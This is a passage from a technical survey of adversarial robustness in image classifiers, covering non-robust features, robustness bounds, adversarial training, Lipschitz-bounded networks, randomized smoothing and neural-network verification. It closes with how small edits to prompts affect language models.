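The second network learned something useful about real photographs, which it should not have done if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when the wrong class was random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed substitute, such as frog for dog. Training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, which is about two brightness levels per value if spread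 evenly over the image.

The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence. In that version, images that visibly showed a dog were always labeled "frog", so a network that relied on shape would have misclassified every dog in the test. In the random version, the perturbations may have leaked some robust information about the new class into the images. Gabriel Goh checked for this later in 2019 and found some leakage with random classes but little with fixed ones.

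Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that this explanation is incomplete. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but hardly any others, and a network trained on them with the wrong labels learned almost nothing about the real classes. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit accidents of a particular model rather than features of the data. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the fragile features helped networks trained on labels but were largely useless for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. These features may be shortcuts for one type of training rather than general properties of the objects.

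### Errors close to every input

A third group of results doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on millions of random test points, yet a directed search found misclassified points close to typical points.

This happens because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. On the inner sphere, a random point's height above an equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a model misclassifies one point in a million. These errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. Even then, the cap starts 4.75 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.21, so the average distance from a random point to the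 nearest error is only about 0.21. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the outer sphere is 0.3 away. Raising the average distance to 0.3 would require lowering the error rate to about one in 100 billion.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended this reasoning in 2018 to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Consider a class that the model assigns to no more than half of all possible images, and let U be the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over all possible images. The share of the class that the model either misclassifies or could misclassify after a perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε is at least

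1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over half of all possible images, then U = 2, and at ε = 1 the share is at least 98.6%. In an image with 10,000 pixels, a perturbation of this size can change each pixel by only 0.01, while two random images are about 41 apart.

Real photographs are far more concentrated. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and a random pattern of pixels almost never looks like a recognizable object. If the images in a class used only half the range of every pixel, U would be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 47. Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, so that each had about as many input values as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks trained on the enlarged digits were still much harder to fool than networks trained on the photographs, so the number of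 pixels alone does not determine robustness. In 2019 Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the geometric effect directly from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that it could not account for all the errors of the best robust models.

### The law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a result that links robustness to the size of the model. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and that the labels contain some noise, such as random mistakes. If the model fits the points more closely than the noise should allow, it must have memorized some of the noise. Under certain assumptions, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

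√(nd/p).

The proof compares the chance that a single smooth function fits the noise with the number of different functions the model can represent. Its main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. To fit a noisy label, the function has to move well away from that average. The chance that a function chosen in advance fits the noisy labels at all n points is about e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

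CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training photographs and d = 3,072 values per photograph. For a model with 10 million parameters, the formula gives √(153.6 million / 10 million), or about 4. A model with only 50,000 parameters, one per photograph, would need an L of about 55, and lowering L to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These calculations leave out constants and assume inputs with a length of about 1, so they show how L changes with model size, not its actual value. Under the law, a smooth fit requires a large model, but training might still produce a large model with a high Lipschitz constant.

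L alone doesn't determine robustness, as the running example showed. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a version of the result for the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, if a classifier fits noisy training data too well, this average distance is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)). In the CIFAR-10 example that is about 0.26, again ignoring constants.

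They tested the prediction on networks that classified at least 99% of their training images correctly. Wider networks had larger average distances on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they also had higher test accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of a better classifier. The attacks used to measure distance can also overestimate it, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test photographs correctly.

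Isoperimetry may not hold for real images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, by Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), drops this assumption and shows that for some data L must be of the order of n^(1/d), no matter how many parameters the model has. The basic reason is that among n points in a bounded region, some pairs are only about n^(−1/d) apart, and if such a pair has different labels, the score must change steeply between them. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which hardly constrains L. If the photographs varied in only 10 independent ways, it would be about 3.

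Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, in which a model with low error on perturbed training examples also has low error on perturbed new ones. Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, found that requiring robust generalization does not change the order of L when the analysis covers all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. When they considered only functions with a small error on perturbed inputs, the required L depended on the size of the perturbation.

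Mandal and colleagues also compared the two formulas with networks trained on MNIST, and n^(1/d) fitted better. This is weak evidence against √(nd/p). They could only estimate a lower bound on L, and both formulas are also lower bounds, so a model that follows one doesn't refute the other. MNIST is also a single, unusually easy dataset.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

If fragile features help a model to predict, giving them up should cost accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that this can happen even with unlimited data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

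- One strong feature equals y with a probability of 95% and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is y times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

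No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under this attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under the attack, so one with 99% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19%. In practice, training for robustness has usually lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes don't overlap as these Gaussian ones do. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels. If that distance is more than 2ε, no point can lie within ε of two images with different labels, so some classifier is both perfectly accurate and ε-robust on all the training images.

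| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

Test images were similarly far from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which either don't make networks smooth enough or produce smooth networks that generalize poorly.

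The measurements show that a suitable classifier exists for the images in these datasets, but not that classes remain separate among all possible photographs or that training can find the classifier. For example, giving each image the label of the training image with the closest pixel values would be robust on the training set, but this method classifies well under half of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

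Learning a robust classifier may take much more data than learning an accurate one. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a simple problem with d input dimensions in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one takes roughly √d examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

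The two sides' proofs are therefore compatible. Accuracy and robustness must conflict where classes overlap or the budget exceeds the distance between them, as with Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits. Von Berg and colleagues make the same point about averages. Even the best possible classifier has a limited average distance to its boundary, and increasing a model's average distance beyond that limit must reduce its accuracy. At the small budgets in the table, the evidence favours Yang and colleagues' view that better training or more data could reduce the loss of accuracy, although nobody has shown that either can eliminate it.

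### Why a fixed radius cannot hold everywhere

The distance between classes also determines whether a model can be robust at every realistic input. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that it can't be if realistic inputs are connected, meaning that any one of them can change gradually into any other without becoming unrealistic along the way. The proof is a chain argument:

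1. Suppose a model labels one image "2" and another "3", and is robust within a fixed radius ε at every realistic image.
2. Choose a series of realistic images that leads from the first to the second, with each less than ε from the one before.
3. The model labels the first image "2". Because it is robust there, it also labels the next image "2".
4. Repeating this step along the chain gives the label "2" to the last image, which contradicts the assumption.

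The model must therefore give every image the same label. If two images are 41 apart and the radius is 0.5, a chain of 83 steps is enough to connect them.

Leino and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the existence of a decision boundary, and avoided the problem by letting the model abstain. Hornischer's version relies only on realistic images, so it fails if those images form clusters more than ε apart, because the model then has to be constant only within each cluster. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest such gaps, but a finite dataset can't rule out in-between images. A handwritten 1 can gradually turn into a 7, and Hornischer argues that in many tasks no clean separation is possible.

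His main theorem does not assume connected inputs or any particular measure of distance. It starts from four principles about a trustworthy behaviour, such as labelling an image "2":

- If the model shows a behaviour robustly at an input, it shows that behaviour there.
- Wherever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it does so robustly.
- If the model does not show a trustworthy behaviour at some input, there is an input, perhaps a different one, at which it robustly does not show it. A clearly written 7 should be robustly "not 2".
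- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the combined behaviour of either showing it or robustly not showing it. This means that no slight change can trick the model into the behaviour.

Suppose the model does not label one image "2" but does label a similar image "2". The combined behaviour then fails at the first image. The combined behaviour is trustworthy by the fourth principle, so by the third it must robustly fail at some input. At that input the model would have to both robustly avoid the label "2" and not robustly avoid it, which is impossible. The four principles therefore rule out any decision boundary between similar inputs. Hornischer adapted the proof from Fitch's paradox, a philosophical argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

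Letting the radius depend on the input avoids the chain argument, because each image then needs only some radius greater than zero. Useful classifiers can meet this condition, but so can nearly all others. Suppose a network outputs "stop sign" whenever its estimated probability is above 0.9. Network scores usually change continuously, so an image with a probability of 0.9001 keeps its label under small enough changes, however badly the network was trained. The radius may be too small for a computer to represent, and setting a minimum radius brings back the chain argument. Hornischer therefore considers this notion of robustness too weak.

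Under his other, probabilistic alternative, a behaviour is robust at an input if the model shows it on randomly drawn nearby inputs with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. This resembles the average-case measure of Han and colleagues. Both alternatives allow useful behaviour by giving up the third principle. Hornischer considers the probabilistic one a promising compromise but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

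The noise test distinguishes between inputs. If the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, only images with scores more than about 0.05 from the boundary at zero pass a threshold of 0.7. The image with a score of 0.5 passes easily, but a directed search can still change its class.

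## Making a model less sensitive and proving it

A model can be easy to certify and still have little robustness. The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels is easy to certify because an input's distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula. But at a score of 0.5 that distance is only 0.005 per pixel, so the classifier is fragile. Brau and colleagues describe the opposite case, a network whose training makes it hard to fool but provides no way to prove that it is.

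Researchers call robust accuracy empirical when they measure it with attacks, and certified when a proof covers every image they count. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, a paper on training networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, write the relation as

certified ≤ true ≤ empirical.

This holds only when both figures refer to the same model, norm and budget. Better attacks and better proofs narrow the gap between the figures without changing the model. Adversarial training changes the model to make it less sensitive, but doesn't prove that it is. Formal verification can prove that an existing model is robust within a given budget. Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing change the model in ways that also make its robustness provable.

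### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form, reduces the loss on the worst perturbed version of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The developer supplies labelled examples, a norm and a budget. One training update then takes four steps:

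1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. For each image, run projected gradient descent against the current model to find a damaging perturbation within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the parameters, keeping the original labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.

For a linear classifier, step 2 has an exact solution. The worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so at ε = 0.004 the loss for the image with a score of 0.5 is computed from a score of 0.1. Because each weight wᵢ contributes ε|wᵢ| to this reduction, training shrinks the weights of pixels that improve the scores by less than ε|wᵢ|, and the classifier comes to depend on fewer, more informative pixels.

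The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Each step of the search needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with a ten-step search takes about 11 times as much computation. Accuracy on unaltered images usually falls too. Chiron and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially on CIFAR-10, then attacked both using AutoAttack with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 61.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.0% to 87.0%.

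Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the search in step 2 can miss the worst perturbation. Training then minimizes only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. It might also reduce this bound merely by masking the model's gradients. Researchers therefore have to test the finished model with stronger attacks than the one used in training.

In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how the method improves with more computation. Their best model trained on 300 million images from a generative model, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The curve they fitted to results from models of different sizes levelled off at about 90%. Brau and colleagues report that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the best model used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy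 on perturbed images also levels off near 90%, because some perturbations within the budget make the original label wrong.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its accuracy on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, Bartoldson and colleagues' model scores 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unaltered images. Later in 2024, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record under attack to 75.3%, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, by suppressing small variations in a trained network's internal values. Both models still misclassify roughly a fifth of the test images under attack that they classify correctly when unaltered.

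### Networks that cannot amplify a perturbation

If a developer knows a network's Lipschitz constant L, the margin divided by √2·L is a certified radius in the ℓ2 norm, and computing it takes one pass through the network. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known L by design, usually 1, because none of its layers can lengthen a perturbation.

Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. Luo and colleagues show in one line that such a matrix preserves the length of any perturbation:

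‖Wδ‖₂² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂²

In two dimensions, the orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections. Multiplying the spectral norms of ordinary layers can greatly overestimate L, but orthogonal layers all have norm 1, so their product is 1 at any depth. Designers also tend to replace the ReLU, which never lengthens a perturbation but erases any part that falls on negative values. Over many layers, this loss of length leaves the network with smaller margins than its L allows. Sorting pairs of numbers or taking absolute values avoids most of the loss, because these functions have slopes of size 1 nearly everywhere.

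Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of keeping the matrices orthogonal during training. The simplest adds a penalty to the loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable step size, a correction based on this penalty changes a stretching factor of s to s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995. But the classification loss pulls the matrix away again at every update, so training ends near orthogonality without quite reaching it, and the developer still has to bound L for the finished network.

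Parameterization removes this uncertainty. The training program adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into an orthogonal one, for example

W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If the off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix θ are 0.7 and 0.2, this formula gives a rotation by their difference, 0.5 radians or about 29°. Any other θ also gives a rotation, so no update can break the constraint. However, the program must evaluate the formula and its gradient for every layer at every training step.

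The newest approach changes the training algorithm to keep W orthogonal throughout training. Each update multiplies W by exp(A), where A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces the computation by approximating exp(A) with the first three terms of its series. This approximation is accurate when A is small, and large networks train in small steps. Once per pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated errors.

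Image networks also need to combine neighbouring pixels. They usually do this by convolution, a weighted sum over a small window that slides across the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped round at its edges, preserves all distances only if one weight is +1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal values by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the others.

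A known L is of little use if the margins are small. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with a Lipschitz-bounded one on a CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24. To get radii like this on many images, developers train with a loss that asks for a minimum margin M, such as

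loss = max(0, √2·L·ε − M)

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255 (about 0.14, a common test budget), the required margin is 0.20. A photograph with a margin of 0.12 adds 0.08 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.3 adds nothing. Leino and colleagues get a similar effect by treating abstention as an extra class, whose score is always √2·L·ε above that of the strongest rival. The network then learns to score the correct class above abstention as well as above the other classes.

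The choice of L also matters when a network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying a trained network's scores by a constant leaves its safe radii unchanged, but fixing L before training changes where the decision boundary ends up. A gap of 5 between the two highest scores makes the cross-entropy loss very small. At L = 128 this gap guarantees a radius of only 5/(√2 × 128), or 0.03, whereas at L = 1 it would require a radius of 3.5, which few photographs can have. Training at L = 1 therefore keeps pushing the boundary outwards, even at the expense of accuracy. Chiron and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10:

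| L fixed in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 budget 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

If L is too low, the network gets so many more answers wrong that its certified accuracy falls too. Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts L automatically until the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

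Certified accuracy has risen steadily with better designs and more data. On CIFAR-10, for perturbations of length up to 36/255, BRONet certified 70.6% of the test photographs in 2025, and LipNeXt certified 73.2% in 2026. With generated images added to the training data, the figures were 78.3% and 81.7%, and the larger LipNeXt model classified 92.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. These perturbations are small, however. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a photograph, changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level. At three times that length, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 55.8%.

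ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a budget of 36/255. Hu and colleagues count this as a gain of more than 3 points over BRONet, but BRONet reached 40.7% with generated training images, which the LipNeXt model did not use. At a budget of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 22.4%. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the network's width, which multiplies its parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy at this budget from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped only up to 64.

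Training takes most of the compute. One pass of the two-billion-parameter model through ImageNet took the equivalent of 18 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors. After training, certifying a new image takes no more compute than making the prediction. The method doesn't yet extend well to transformers, because ordinary self-attention has no finite global L, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

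### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose internal structure is unknown. It builds a new, smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies every copy with the original model, and returns the most common answer. If p_A is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and p_B the probability of the runner-up, the smoothed classifier cannot change its answer within an ℓ2 radius of

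r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula also uses a Lipschitz constant. Moving the input shifts all its noisy copies together. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds of copies largely overlap, so the share of votes for each class can change only slightly. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original model. The difference between two such functions has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius.

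The linear classifier shows that the formula can't be improved without more information about the model. With σ = 0.5, the image with a score of 0.5 keeps its class under noise with probability Φ(0.5/0.5), or 84.1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.159) = −1, the formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, exactly the distance to the decision boundary. A deep network with the same probabilities may have a larger safe radius, but this can't be proved from the votes alone.

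Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the votes to calculate a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 certified images may include about ten with false certificates. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds on one graphics processor.

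The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The maximum would be 1.2 with 1,000 copies and 2.2 with a million, so going from 100,000 copies to a million adds only 0.3. For the linear classifier with σ = 0.1, all 100,000 copies would nearly always receive the same class, but the certified radius could not exceed 0.38, although the true distance is 0.5.

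More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise is as large as the difference between black and mid-grey. The original classifier usually has to train on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 1, and their smoothed classifier correctly classified 57% of the unaltered photographs. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share to 54% by using a pretrained image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

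These guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier. If an operator certifies a model by majority vote but deploys the original model with one pass per image to save time, the certificate does not cover the deployed model.

### Formal verification

A verifier takes a trained network, an input and a perturbation size ε, and tries to prove that the network is ε-robust at that input. A complete verifier, given unlimited time, either proves it or finds a counterexample. It can also narrow down the largest safe radius by testing different values of ε. If a proof succeeds at 0.004 and a counterexample exists at 0.006, the next attempt uses 0.005, and each attempt halves the remaining range.

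One approach passes the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let the variable s be 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities describe its output v exactly:

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u·s,  v ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

The constraints force v = z when s = 1 and v = 0 when s = 0. The solver searches for an input within the budget at which another class scores at least as high as the original one. In the worst case it has to consider every on/off pattern, which is also why L is hard to compute exactly.

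Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An artificial benchmark in the 2026 verification competition shows why. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, starts from a logical formula whose variables are true or false and builds a small ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A method that could quickly verify all such networks could also quickly decide whether any given formula can be true, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

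Fast verifiers therefore begin with bounds instead of exact patterns. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

F(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This equals 1.5 − |x|, so its lowest value is 0.5 and the class never changes. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the range of each number. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method gives F a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is too low to prove that the class never changes, because it allows both ReLUs to be on at once, which can't happen.

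Linear bound propagation tracks how each number depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines sum to 1, so F is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. In larger networks the straight lines leave some slack in the bounds. Verifiers remove it by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example, if the range is split at x = 0, one ReLU is 0 throughout each half, and even simple intervals then give the correct minimum of 0.5. Every split can double the number of cases, so a verifier needs tight bounds to keep the number of splits small.

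The annual verification competition measures progress with these methods. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first. In the main track it solved 3,164 tasks, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, a newcomer, solved 3,108. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code.

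The competition also tests whether the proofs are right. Programs earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An early prototype accounted for 955 of these failures, another program for 94, and α,β-CROWN for one. Rounding causes some problems because a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded arithmetic a computer performs. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs.

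Certificates from Lipschitz constants have the same weakness. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for Leino and colleagues' method, according to Brau and colleagues. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. One remedy is to estimate each layer's norm with a method that approaches it from above, so that stopping early makes the certified distance too small rather than too large.

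How large a network a verifier can handle depends on what it has to prove. The competition includes VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the narrow tasks are far easier. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and face perturbations of one brightness level. α,β-CROWN has run on complete 10,000-image test sets for convolutional networks of about seven layers, but these networks were trained partly on the largest loss that interval bounds allow, which makes them easier to verify.

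Even there, verification leaves some cases undecided. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images for a standard network and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, which puts robust accuracy between 60.3% and 74.6%. The ranges overlap, so these results don't show which network is more robust. The wider network's undecided images would take more than 16 days of computing if run one after another, and they would still be undecided.

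### Certified and empirical results at the same budgets

These methods can be compared fairly only on the same dataset, with the same norm and perturbation budget. Results from attacks are given as "at most" and results from proofs as "at least".

| Dataset and budget | Model | Evidence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training with 300 million generated images (2024) | AutoAttack | 93.7% | At most 73.7% |
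| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Seven-layer network trained for verification (2026) | α,β-CROWN | 57.2% | At least 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 (2026) | AutoAttack | 87.0% | At most 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Lipschitz-bounded ResNet-18, LiST training with a margin offset (2026) | AutoAttack | 76.9% | At most 53.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | Randomized smoothing (2019) | Sampling with 99.9% confidence | 57% | At least 37% |
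| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt with two billion parameters (2026) | Lipschitz constant | 41.0% | At least 22.4% |

Loose proofs account for at most 1.3 points of the 38-point difference between the two models at 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. Its developers gave up much of its accuracy on unaltered images to make it easy to verify. The adversarially trained model's true robust accuracy could be anything up to 73.7%, and no existing verifier could determine it for a network of that size.

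The gap is smaller in the ResNet-18 results, where the Lipschitz-bounded network was 9 points behind the adversarially trained one under the same attack. The Lipschitz-bounded network also provides certificates for 63.1% of the images at the smaller budget of 36/255. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images than the Lipschitz-bounded network, but it needs thousands of passes per image and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. The number of passes makes smoothing hardly practical for certifying every frame of a video as it arrives, though a developer who certifies a few images offline might prefer it.

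### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate doesn't establish that the prediction is correct. A wrong prediction may also have a large radius, and the images a model receives in use have no labels to check the prediction against.

The size of the guarantee depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. An ℓ2 radius of r ensures robustness in the ℓ∞ norm only up to r/√d, so for an image with 10,000 pixels the smoothing radius of 1.16 covers changes of about 0.012 per pixel, or three brightness levels. Many harmless changes are far larger in either norm. If a picture contains a vertical edge between black and white, 100 pixels tall, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes 100 values by 1. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 10, but a viewer would barely notice it.

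Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if someone describes them mathematically. The 2026 competition includes digits that a generative model has slanted, and photographs of rooms from a camera that moves or turns. The camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Certified accuracy covers only the test images. A Lipschitz-bounded network can compute a radius for each new image, but the radius doesn't show whether the image resembles the training data. A photograph of an object outside the model's classes can receive a confident label and a large radius.

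Proofs that cover every possible input exist only for small networks with few inputs. Some of the competition's tasks involve controllers whose state is two to six numbers, and the verifier has to prove a safety property for all states within fixed limits. This is possible because engineers can specify what a safe controller must do in every state, whereas proofs about image classifiers have to start from individual labelled examples.

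## Small changes to the text given to language models

A pixel's brightness can change by a thousandth, but the smallest change to a text is to add, delete or replace one character, and even that can reverse its meaning. In the sentence "The grey tablets are now safe for children," replacing the "e" in "grey" with an "a" only changes the spelling from British to American, while replacing the "w" in "now" with a "t" reverses the advice. The two edits are the same size when measured by the number of letters changed.

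A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes an answer by adding one token at a time. Deliberately chosen text can change a model's behaviour in many ways, but researchers who study prompt sensitivity mostly look at ordinary changes that keep the prompt's meaning. They measure the effect of these changes by the model's accuracy on a task.

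### What counts as a small change

Researchers define a small change to a text in four main ways:

- **Edit distance** is the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to get from one text to the other. Typos and stray spaces are small by this measure.
- **Synonym substitution** replaces single words with others from an approved list.
- **Paraphrase** allows any rewording that keeps the meaning.
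- **Formatting** changes the layout around the content, such as "Answer:" to "ANSWER -", or options labelled A to D to options labelled 1 to 4.

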